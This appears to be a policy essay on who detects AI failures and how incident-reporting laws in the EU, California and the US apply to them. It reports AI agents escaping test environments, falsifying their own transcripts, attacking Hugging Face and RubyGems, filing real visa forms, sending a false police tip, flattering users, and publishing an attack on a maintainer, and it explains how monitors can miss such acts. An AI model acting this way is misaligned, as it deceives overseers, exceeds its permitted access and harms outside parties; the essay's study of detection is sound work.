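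The same search did not lead OpenAI to warn RubyGems, which had not heard from the company before the researchers published. Willison (2026) suggests in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that OpenAI either still could not find the attack in its records or knew and kept quiet. A third possibility is that its review had not yet reached the runs from May. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that OpenAI was investigating the claim in mid-September.

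The case against OpenAI's agents is circumstantial but fairly strong. Many packages had "oai" in their names or in the details of their supposed authors, and the code looked as if a language model had written it. The agents also collected the same sort of documents, with similar tricks, as a group of agents that had taken over disused wikis and that OpenAI has confirmed were its own. Kitts and colleagues could identify a likely culprit from public packages alone because the attack had left its evidence in them. Nobody outside OpenAI could have examined the Australian intrusion in this way.

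Anthropic also searched 481 million past transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Spot checks are very unlikely to find failures this rare. If ten of those transcripts showed an agent attacking an outside organisation, someone who read a random million would have about a 2% chance of finding even one. Software can read all 481 million, but at one false alarm per million, staff would have to review about 481 harmless cases to find the ten bad ones.

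A monitor that checks for bad intentions could miss some of these cases. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, the model Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. The model was uploading a malicious package to a real public library, but its reasoning might have looked innocent to such a monitor.

Network logs might have revealed the problem sooner, since a test environment that is meant to be closed should not send traffic to outside websites. In an August letter, Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked Anthropic whether it or its testing partner Irregular had seen unexpected traffic before 23 July and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. Anthropic had not answered the first question by then. It made its disclosure public on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI did, so OpenAI's admission may well have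 prompted the search.

### Real forms and a false murder tip

Two later discoveries at Anthropic concerned ordinary web forms. One model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

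In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, writing, "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). Anthropic found the tip in late September and told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The police criticised the delay. Hoefer points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) that such an event has at least three separate clocks.

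Hugging Face and RubyGems had security staff who were looking for intruders and knew how to read the traces an attack leaves on a server. The police and the State Department received submissions through forms meant for the public. Police often get false tips from people, so a detective who dismissed this one would have had no particular reason to suspect an AI model or to report the tip to anyone. If Anthropic had not searched its own records, the tip would probably have stayed on file, attributed to a crank.

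### Misuse that only the developer could see

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it worked out the scale of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and brought in the authorities.

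As the developer, Anthropic had an unusual advantage because it could see the instructions for all the attacks and knew that Claude was doing most of the work, while each target could see at most the attack on itself. This is probably the best result in the table, but the detection lag is unknown because Anthropic did not say when the campaign began. Outside security researchers also complained that its report lacked the technical details they needed to check the account or look for the same attackers elsewhere.

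The advantage disappears if attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, since no company then has a log of what they did. Their victims would have to catch them, as Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents, and might never learn which model the attackers had used.

### What users and families notice

Users are the first to notice a fault when it is obvious, affects many people at once and appears in the system's answers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people and agree with almost anything they said. Users posted examples over the weekend, including one in which the model praised someone for giving up their medication. OpenAI began restoring the old version on Monday 28 April.

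OpenAI's own account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for flattery, its standard evaluations looked good, and the people who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. The company released the update on the basis of those results, and later said this was the wrong decision.

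A person being harmed may be the least able to recognise it. Adam Raine, aged 16, discussed suicide with ChatGPT over several months before he died in April 2025. His parents found the conversations when they searched his phone for an explanation, and they sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, OpenAI's automatic moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

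If the complaint is right, OpenAI's software detected the danger months before his family did, but the warning reached no one who could act on it. In an earlier case, the mother of a 14-year-old in Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her son's death. In both cases a parent had to find the conversations, suspect that they mattered and persuade a lawyer to take the case. Families without access to a child's phone or account can't do that, so there may be similar deaths that nobody has linked to a chatbot.

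*Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, by Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos and colleagues (2021), describes cases in which ordinary users noticed harmful behaviour in software, tested it together and publicised the result. In one case, Twitter used an algorithm to choose which part of a large photograph to show in a preview. In September 2020 users noticed that the previews seemed to show white faces more often than black ones, and thousands posted their own experiments. Twitter said it had tested for bias before launch and found none. Its next study, published in May 2021, found a 4% difference in favour of white people and an 8% difference in favour of women, and the company stopped using the algorithm for most photographs.

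The users were right that the preference existed, but their most striking examples made it look much stronger than Twitter found it to be. User reports are good evidence that a fault exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is, because people share surprising results more readily than dull ones.

### Counts by detector

No incident database appears to count AI failures by who noticed them. The AI Incident Database records the developer, the organisation using the system and the people harmed. It has no field for who noticed the failure, judging by the data fields that *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists. AIAAIC, a similar database, comes closest by recording a "media trigger".

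Some projects count the failures that one kind of observer finds. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched X for posts with evidence that an AI system had deceived the people using it or defied instructions. The researchers collected 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026, and used a cheap language model to discard about 95% of them. A stronger model scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5, meaning that misbehaviour was a more likely explanation than an ordinary error. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

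About three-quarters of the 698 cases got the lowest qualifying score, often because the evidence was incomplete or the behaviour minor. None scored 9 and only one scored 8. In that case, a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking him, which he noticed straight away because he was the target.

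Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while posts that merely discussed such behaviour rose by a factor of 1.7. More talk about the subject is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. But the increase doesn't show that AI systems were behaving worse, because incident counts also rise when people use AI more.

The researchers checked the scoring model against two human experts on 52 posts. The model's scores agreed with the experts' joint verdict slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). The test was small, and people can fake screenshots. Still, the method can find an incident within minutes of someone posting it, and the researchers conclude that conventional databases systematically miss such cases.

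The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds, counted more than 300 loss-of-control incidents in July 2026, nearly twice June's total, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the research group METR has compiled a list of 44 serious cases involving agents from major developers. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst cases. Those researchers could then establish who saw the first sign of trouble and what they did about it, which a screenshot or news story seldom reveals.

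### Who exposes corporate fraud

Economists have studied who detects corporate fraud, which has a longer record than AI failures. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. They calculated each group's share of the detections after excluding frauds that the companies' own management had revealed.

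| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |

The auditors and the SEC, whose job is to police company accounts, together found 17% of the frauds, no more than employees did. Financial analysts, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) and others found the rest. The researchers conclude that fraud detection "takes a village". Many of the people who exposed a fraud had come across the evidence while doing other work.

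Financial rewards led more employees to expose fraud. American law lets someone who reveals a fraud against the government claim part of the money it recovers, and the government is a large customer in health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% of those elsewhere. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, quit under pressure or ended up in a different job at the company.

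AI developers' employees have similar access to the evidence. OpenAI's staff saw signs of the agents' activity in May, and its testers had doubts about GPT-4o. In fraud cases, though, the managers responsible know about the fraud and hide it, so the main obstacle is getting someone to speak up. But OpenAI and Anthropic did not know what some of their agents had done. A reward would not have led an employee to report the false police tip in August, because nobody had yet found it. For failures that nobody has noticed, paying for better searches of the logs is likely to achieve more than paying informants.

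The low figure for auditors doesn't prove that audits are useless either, because the study could not count frauds that auditors prevented by making companies correct their accounts before publishing them. A count of AI failures would likewise miss the ones that safety testing prevented.

### What never reaches the public record

A fault that a developer finds and fixes before release usually leaves no public trace. The exceptions are mostly faults that the developer or a government tester chose to write about. The public record therefore makes safety testing look less effective than it is, because it contains the faults that testing missed and few of those it caught.

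Failures that nobody recognises are missing from incident records, which makes AI systems look safer than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems produce 100 failures that users can see and 100 that show up only in developers' logs. If users recognise and report 40 of the first kind and developers find and disclose 5 of the second, the records will contain eight times as many visible failures as hidden ones, although the two are equally common.

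The databases also narrow what gets recorded. The AI Incident Database relies on news reports and a few people. Seven submitters supplied more than 70% of its incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. The companies responsible seldom add their own accounts. Of the 962 incidents examined in *From Incidents to Insights*, only 48 had an official response on file.

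Atherton (2026) acknowledges in *AI Incident Roundup* that which incidents the database records depends heavily on its editors. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Many came from Kosovo, because a few reports about faked election videos had led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases. Kosovo probably has no more deepfakes than many countries where nobody has done a similar search.

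The dates in that batch also show that some harms surface slowly. At least eight of the 11 entries about chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice concern events that took place ten months or more before the editors added them, while at least eight of the 11 about AI agents and cybersecurity date from 2026. Families and courts move more slowly than security teams, which would explain part of the difference. Some of the delay also arose because the editors were catching up on older news stories about chatbots.

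As with published test results, the developers that search hardest for failures may look the worst. All eight failures described earlier came from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they make widely used models and partly because they searched their records and disclosed some of what they found.

One way to estimate what everyone has missed comes from biologists who count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For AI failures, two independent searches could serve as the two catches. If the first finds *a* failures, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

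N = *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose a developer finds 60 failures in its logs, outside researchers find 40, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. Together they have found 88 different failures, so about 112 remain undiscovered.

The method assumes that a failure found in one search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. If both searches catch the conspicuous failures and miss the subtle ones, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Mengesha and colleagues think the two best-known incident databases draw largely on the same sources, so they would be a poor choice. Developers' logs and victims' security records would be better.

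The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales used another method to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2024), they studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, which had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny after the accounting firm collapsed in 2002. By comparing how often frauds came to light at these companies and at others, they estimated that only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times. The searches after the Hugging Face breach similarly increased scrutiny, and uncovered several failures that had gone unnoticed for weeks or months. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough about how they searched for anyone to calculate a comparable share.

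### Which failures each group can see

Users are well placed to notice faults in a system's answers, especially if the fault is new and thousands of people encounter it on the same day. They can easily miss a fault that suits them, such as mild flattery, or one that develops over months of private conversation. Families can sometimes see the effects of those conversations, but usually after the harm is done.

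Organisations with good security teams can catch an agent that breaks into their systems, and may do so before its developer notices, but they can rarely tell whose agent it is. An organisation that receives a plausible form, email or payment from an agent may not notice anything odd, so the developer's logs are likely to be the only evidence. Those logs are also the best place to look for misuse spread over many victims, agents that misbehave in internal tests, and warning signs that have not yet led to harm.

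Outsiders can notice some serious AI failures when the evidence is public, as Kitts and colleagues did with RubyGems and an Atlanta television station did with Waymo's school-bus violations. Government testers have been the first to find several flaws in models, mostly by attacking the models before or soon after release rather than by monitoring their use.

Regulators have been most useful in recognising that separate events have a common cause. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after identifying 11 crashes since 2018 in which a Tesla using driver assistance had crashed where emergency crews were working. Police, drivers and reporters already knew about individual crashes, but each could have looked like one inattentive driver's mistake. The investigation led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023.

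NHTSA could do this because car crashes are hard to hide and several sources alert it to them. The State Department had 20 strange applications on its website, and the Philadelphia police had one strange tip. Neither had a reason to share this information with the other, and no agency was collecting such cases from both.

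## Whether duties to report incidents bring failures to light sooner

If developers had been required to report incidents to a single agency, one official might have seen both the visa applications and the false murder tip. But nobody has yet measured whether reporting laws shorten the time it takes to detect failures, and no regulator appears to have published a count of the incidents reported under a frontier AI law. California's first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027, the day New York's reporting duty begins. For now, the best way to test these rules is to apply them to known failures.

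### The Hugging Face intrusion under European law

OpenAI reported its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. OpenAI may not have been required to report it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's analysis *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

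- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for AI products with a specific purpose, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The break-in injured nobody, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a serious enough violation of rights. The remaining criterion is harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

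The Commission has tried to fill the gap. In its guidelines, it also counts serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", such as a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI argues that since the model itself causes the breach in that example, the wording can also cover a model that attacks someone else's computers. A voluntary code of practice on model safety, separate from the one on marking AI content, requires a report when a model's involvement leads to such a breach. OpenAI has signed the model safety code, but neither it nor the guidelines are binding on courts.

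The Act also generally applies only to models on the European market, and the internal model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. But some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including the internal model's role. OpenAI might have had no duty to report if the incident had involved only internal models.

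OpenAI's report is weak evidence that the European duty works, because the company told the public about the break-in a day after learning that its agents were responsible. It apparently did not tell the AI Office about the RubyGems attack, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this. But if OpenAI had not yet found the RubyGems attack in its records, a clearer definition would have made no difference.

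### The same intrusion under SB 53

California requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require serious harm to have already happened.

| What developers must report in California | Does the Hugging Face intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, for the same reason |
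| A catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No, the known harm was far smaller |
| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Possibly, because some agents falsified their own transcripts |

The last category is the only one that might have applied. About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them later took part in the attack. They had got round the measures meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. Lawyers could reasonably have disagreed about whether this showed a higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes the first judgement. It is also unclear whether SB 53 covered the internal model, because the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public information does not show whether this one was trained with that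 many.

A California executive order, N-9-26, directs state officials to recommend a better definition. LawAI proposes a list of events that developers would have to report even if no one was harmed, including a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and theft of unreleased weights. This is a clear improvement, because an engineer can much more easily establish that an agent left its test environment than that the risk of catastrophe has "materially" increased. LawAI would also apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size, and let the Office of Emergency Services add categories without waiting for the legislature.

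### The White House demand

The federal government had no such definition when it told companies to report incidents. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the leaders of President Trump's AI task force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They added that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

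The statement also cites no statute and does not define an incident, so despite the headline it is a demand and not yet a mandate. A company might still obey, because the same administration used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models off the market.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that the meeting included no discussion of new laws or rules. The task force's 120-day deadline for settling the government's approach falls in mid-February 2027.

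### Near misses

The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

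Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had something to report in late May, when staff noticed an agent using the internet without permission. That was about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The visa applications would count too, although they involved no hacking. But the definition leaves out the espionage campaign that used Claude, because the hackers told the model what to do. An agency that collected only control incidents would miss that kind of misuse.

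Hoefer argues for collecting reports of near misses because they can reveal what nearly fails again and again, not just what failed once in an accident. Near misses are also far more common than disasters, so officials could see a pattern sooner.

The drawback of a duty to report incidents is the number of reports it could produce. When OpenAI replayed real programming tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra about 630 times per million tasks. If a developer sent each of these to an agency as a separate report, the agency could easily overlook the few that mattered. Companies could send the minor cases in a monthly table and report immediately only when an agent reached an outside system. That requires an agreed scale of severity, which the three agencies list as future work. LawAI would have developers report near misses that they consider important to public safety.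 This limits the number of reports, but relies on the judgement of staff like those who let OpenAI's agents carry on in June.

The federal guidance could become binding through California law. Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal guidance as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if the guidance sets reporting standards that are at least roughly as strict. A company that opted for the guidance would then violate state law if it didn't comply with it.

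### When the clock starts

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York will allow 72 hours. Europe's code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when the company learns that its model was involved.

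The Australian breach shows how much these differences could matter. The table assumes that each rule covered the breach, that it happened on 19 June, and that OpenAI discovered it on 12 August. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by that date at the latest.

| Deadline | Latest date for a report | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| None (OpenAI emailed the Australian agency) | 10 September | 83 |
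| 15 days after discovery | 27 August | 69 |
| 5 days after discovery | 17 August | 59 |
| 72 hours after discovery | 15 August | 57 |
| Immediately on discovery | 12 August | 54 |

The strictest of the three deadlines would have saved 26 days, but no deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened the 54 days before discovery. If OpenAI had searched its logs twice as quickly, it would have saved 27 days even without a deadline.

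Counting the reporting deadline from the incident itself would push companies to search faster, but it would also penalise a company that found an old failure through an honest search. A compromise would be to count from when the company first had evidence from which a competent team should have recognised the incident. In the Hugging Face case, that might have been the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Companies and regulators would argue about that date in hard cases, but courts in negligence suits already decide what a careful person should have known.

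A very short deadline has a drawback, because early reports are often wrong. Hugging Face knew within days that an AI agent had attacked it but could not tell whose agent it was. The usual remedy is a brief first notice followed by a full report. SB 53 requires only a "short and plain" description and lets the developer decide whether to correct or add to it later.

### Who receives the report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at TWA.

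California's law could repeat this problem. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies but, LawAI points out, not to other developers whose models could fail in the same way. The public will get only an annual summary without names, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. LawAI wants the state to be able to send confidential alerts to other developers and to publish anonymised findings promptly when they are urgent.

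SB 53's reporting section does not require the developer to tell the victim either. A developer could therefore file a complete report with the state while the organisation its agent had broken into kept using passwords that had been stolen. The federal guidance lists contacting the affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information with the public as separate practices, which is sensible because each audience needs different information. For example, RubyGems needed to know which packages to delete, while another developer would need to know how the agents had got out.

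Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so the researchers who traced the RubyGems attack could have used that route. The office must review developers' reports, but the rule says only that it "may" review those from the public, and a busy agency may well not do so.

The recipient's power to act on a report matters as much as who receives it. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation. LawAI recommends letting officials compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and publish the results. It also recommends requiring developers to keep evidence for five years. Without such powers, an official who received a vague report could do little except ask for more information.

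### Punishment and candour

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use the same details to show what the company knew and when. Punishing companies for failures gives them a reason both to prevent failures and to keep quiet about those that occur.

A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose a company faces a penalty *F* if it reports a failure and a penalty *G* if it hides the failure and gets caught, which happens with probability *p*. If the company cares only about money, it reports when

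*F* < *p* × *G*

Suppose a company faces a $1 million penalty whether it reports a failure or is caught hiding it, and the authorities catch 10% of hidden failures. Reporting costs $1 million for certain and hiding costs $100,000 on average, so the company will hide the failure. It would report if the penalty after reporting were below $100,000, or if the penalty for hiding were above $10 million. Better detection alone would not be enough, because with equal penalties hiding is still slightly cheaper on average even if the authorities catch 99% of hidden failures.

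In 1994 the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that a regulator can encourage reporting without giving up much deterrence. In this example, the regulator would charge a company slightly less than $100,000 if it reported a failure. Companies would then report their failures, and they would have almost as much reason to prevent them, because a failure would still cost about as much on average as before. Complete immunity would also encourage reporting, but it would remove the penalty for the failure.

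The theory has some support from environmental law. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduced penalties for plants that disclosed their own violations. They found in 2008 that plants were more likely to report violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if they had immunity for what they disclosed, which suggests that leniency and the threat of punishment work best together.

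Aviation has the best-known example of leniency. After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Many pilots did not trust the FAA enough to report their mistakes to it, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot files within ten days of breaking a rule, the FAA generally waives any fine or suspension. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

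The scheme now receives about 100,000 reports a year and has led to many safety alerts, but nobody has established how many crashes it prevented. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s for many reasons. For example, at about the time the scheme began, the FAA ordered airlines to install alarms that warn pilots when they are getting too close to the ground. NASA also cautions that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

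Denmark provides clearer evidence on reporting itself. In 2001 it made reports from aviation staff compulsory and confidential, and protected staff who reported from punishment, while keeping penalties for failing to report. Danish air traffic controllers had filed about 15 reports in the previous year, and 980 in the first year under the new law. Mistakes can't have risen that much in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from mistakes that controllers would not have reported before. The figures don't show whether flying became safer as a result.

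Two differences between AI companies and pilots weaken the comparison. A pilot who conceals a dangerous flaw may die from it, while a developer who conceals one may profit by launching sooner. Radar and flight recorders also make many aviation errors hard to hide, whereas the only record of an agent's misbehaviour may be in the developer's own logs. Individual engineers are more like pilots, so a neutral body that took confidential reports from them and had no power to punish anyone could probably learn things that companies leave out of official reports.

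The Trump administration moved towards leniency at a White House meeting on 12 November, when task force officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. They thought the usual enforcement standards might discourage AI companies from reporting incidents. This account comes from an unnamed official quoted by Eastland (2026) in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. A month earlier, the same task force had warned that it would not tolerate late notification.

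Combining the two positions could work, as it did for the environmental agency, but neither is firm enough yet. The October demand had no stated penalty. The November advice gives companies little they could rely on in court, because it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and California was already preparing to sue OpenAI. A company's lawyer would also want to know whether an agency could act on an old report after the 12 months ended.

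Congress has given companies that report incidents firmer protection in a different law. The 2022 statute, known as CIRCIA, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours, and it stops regulators and plaintiffs from using those reports against the company. They can still use evidence they obtain elsewhere, so a company that reports can still be held liable for the underlying fault. But more than four years later, the rule that would bring the duty into force was still awaiting White House review, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The duty also applies to the victims of attacks, not to the developers whose AI agents carry them out.

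Candour also depends on who receives the reports. NASA's independence helped persuade pilots to report. Officials at CAISSI, the federal testing centre that helped write the October guidance, now answer informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A company that has quarrelled with the administration might hesitate to send it a frank account of its own failures. Europe's code of practice offers companies a small reassurance that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could go further and treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

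### Employees who speak up

Protecting whistleblowers raises the chance that a hidden failure comes out, which makes it riskier for a company to stay silent. In the earlier calculation, if the authorities learned of half the hidden failures instead of a tenth, the company would report whenever the penalty for reporting was below $500,000.

What happened to most of those who exposed corporate frauds gives employees good reason to want protection. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

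SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it mainly covers warnings about catastrophic danger or violations of the law itself. An ordinary engineer who noticed OpenAI's agents on the internet in May would have struggled to meet either condition, though California's general whistleblower law might have helped. The state's high threshold for an incident therefore weakens its whistleblower protection as well. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

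None of this helps with a failure that no employee has noticed.

### A duty to look

Companies may have missed many failures. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Google and Meta have acknowledged that their models escaped from tests and broke into outside systems, and that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer of 2026.

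Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's agents cause 100 incidents a year, and the developer notices 10 of them and voluntarily reports five.

| Situation | Incidents noticed | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Duty to report, same monitoring | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Duty to report, less monitoring | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| Duty to report and to look | 40 | 100% | 40 |

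If monitoring stays the same, 90 incidents go undiscovered even when the company fully complies with a reporting duty. If the company cuts back its monitoring to avoid finding incidents it would have to report, the duty produces fewer reports than having no law. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen described this risk in 1994, when she showed that holding companies liable for their employees' crimes can discourage the companies from investigating, because an investigation makes punishment more likely.

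There is no evidence that an AI developer has cut its monitoring for this reason, and OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their old records after the Hugging Face break-in. But SB 53 already creates a milder form of the same incentive. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company to the state. LawAI notes that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly, and recommends replacing the summaries with quarterly risk reports and requiring developers to maintain "reasonable incident detection procedures".

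The word "reasonable" would need a definition. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend routing any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway, and checking that the monitors work. They also advise companies to create a channel for outsiders to report incidents. With such a channel, OpenAI's victims would not have had to guess whom to contact. Johnson reports that the agencies also warn against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Following that advice would require a considerable change. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this work because there is too much data for people to read.

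Monitoring also costs money, and its logs can expose confidential material, so a small developer running a few agents shouldn't need the same system as OpenAI. To test whether a company's monitoring is adequate, an auditor could have an agent do something forbidden but harmless, such as contacting a server that the auditor controls, and record how long the company takes to notice. Repeating this a few dozen times a year would let a regulator measure that delay directly, which it could not do by counting the reports that companies choose to file.
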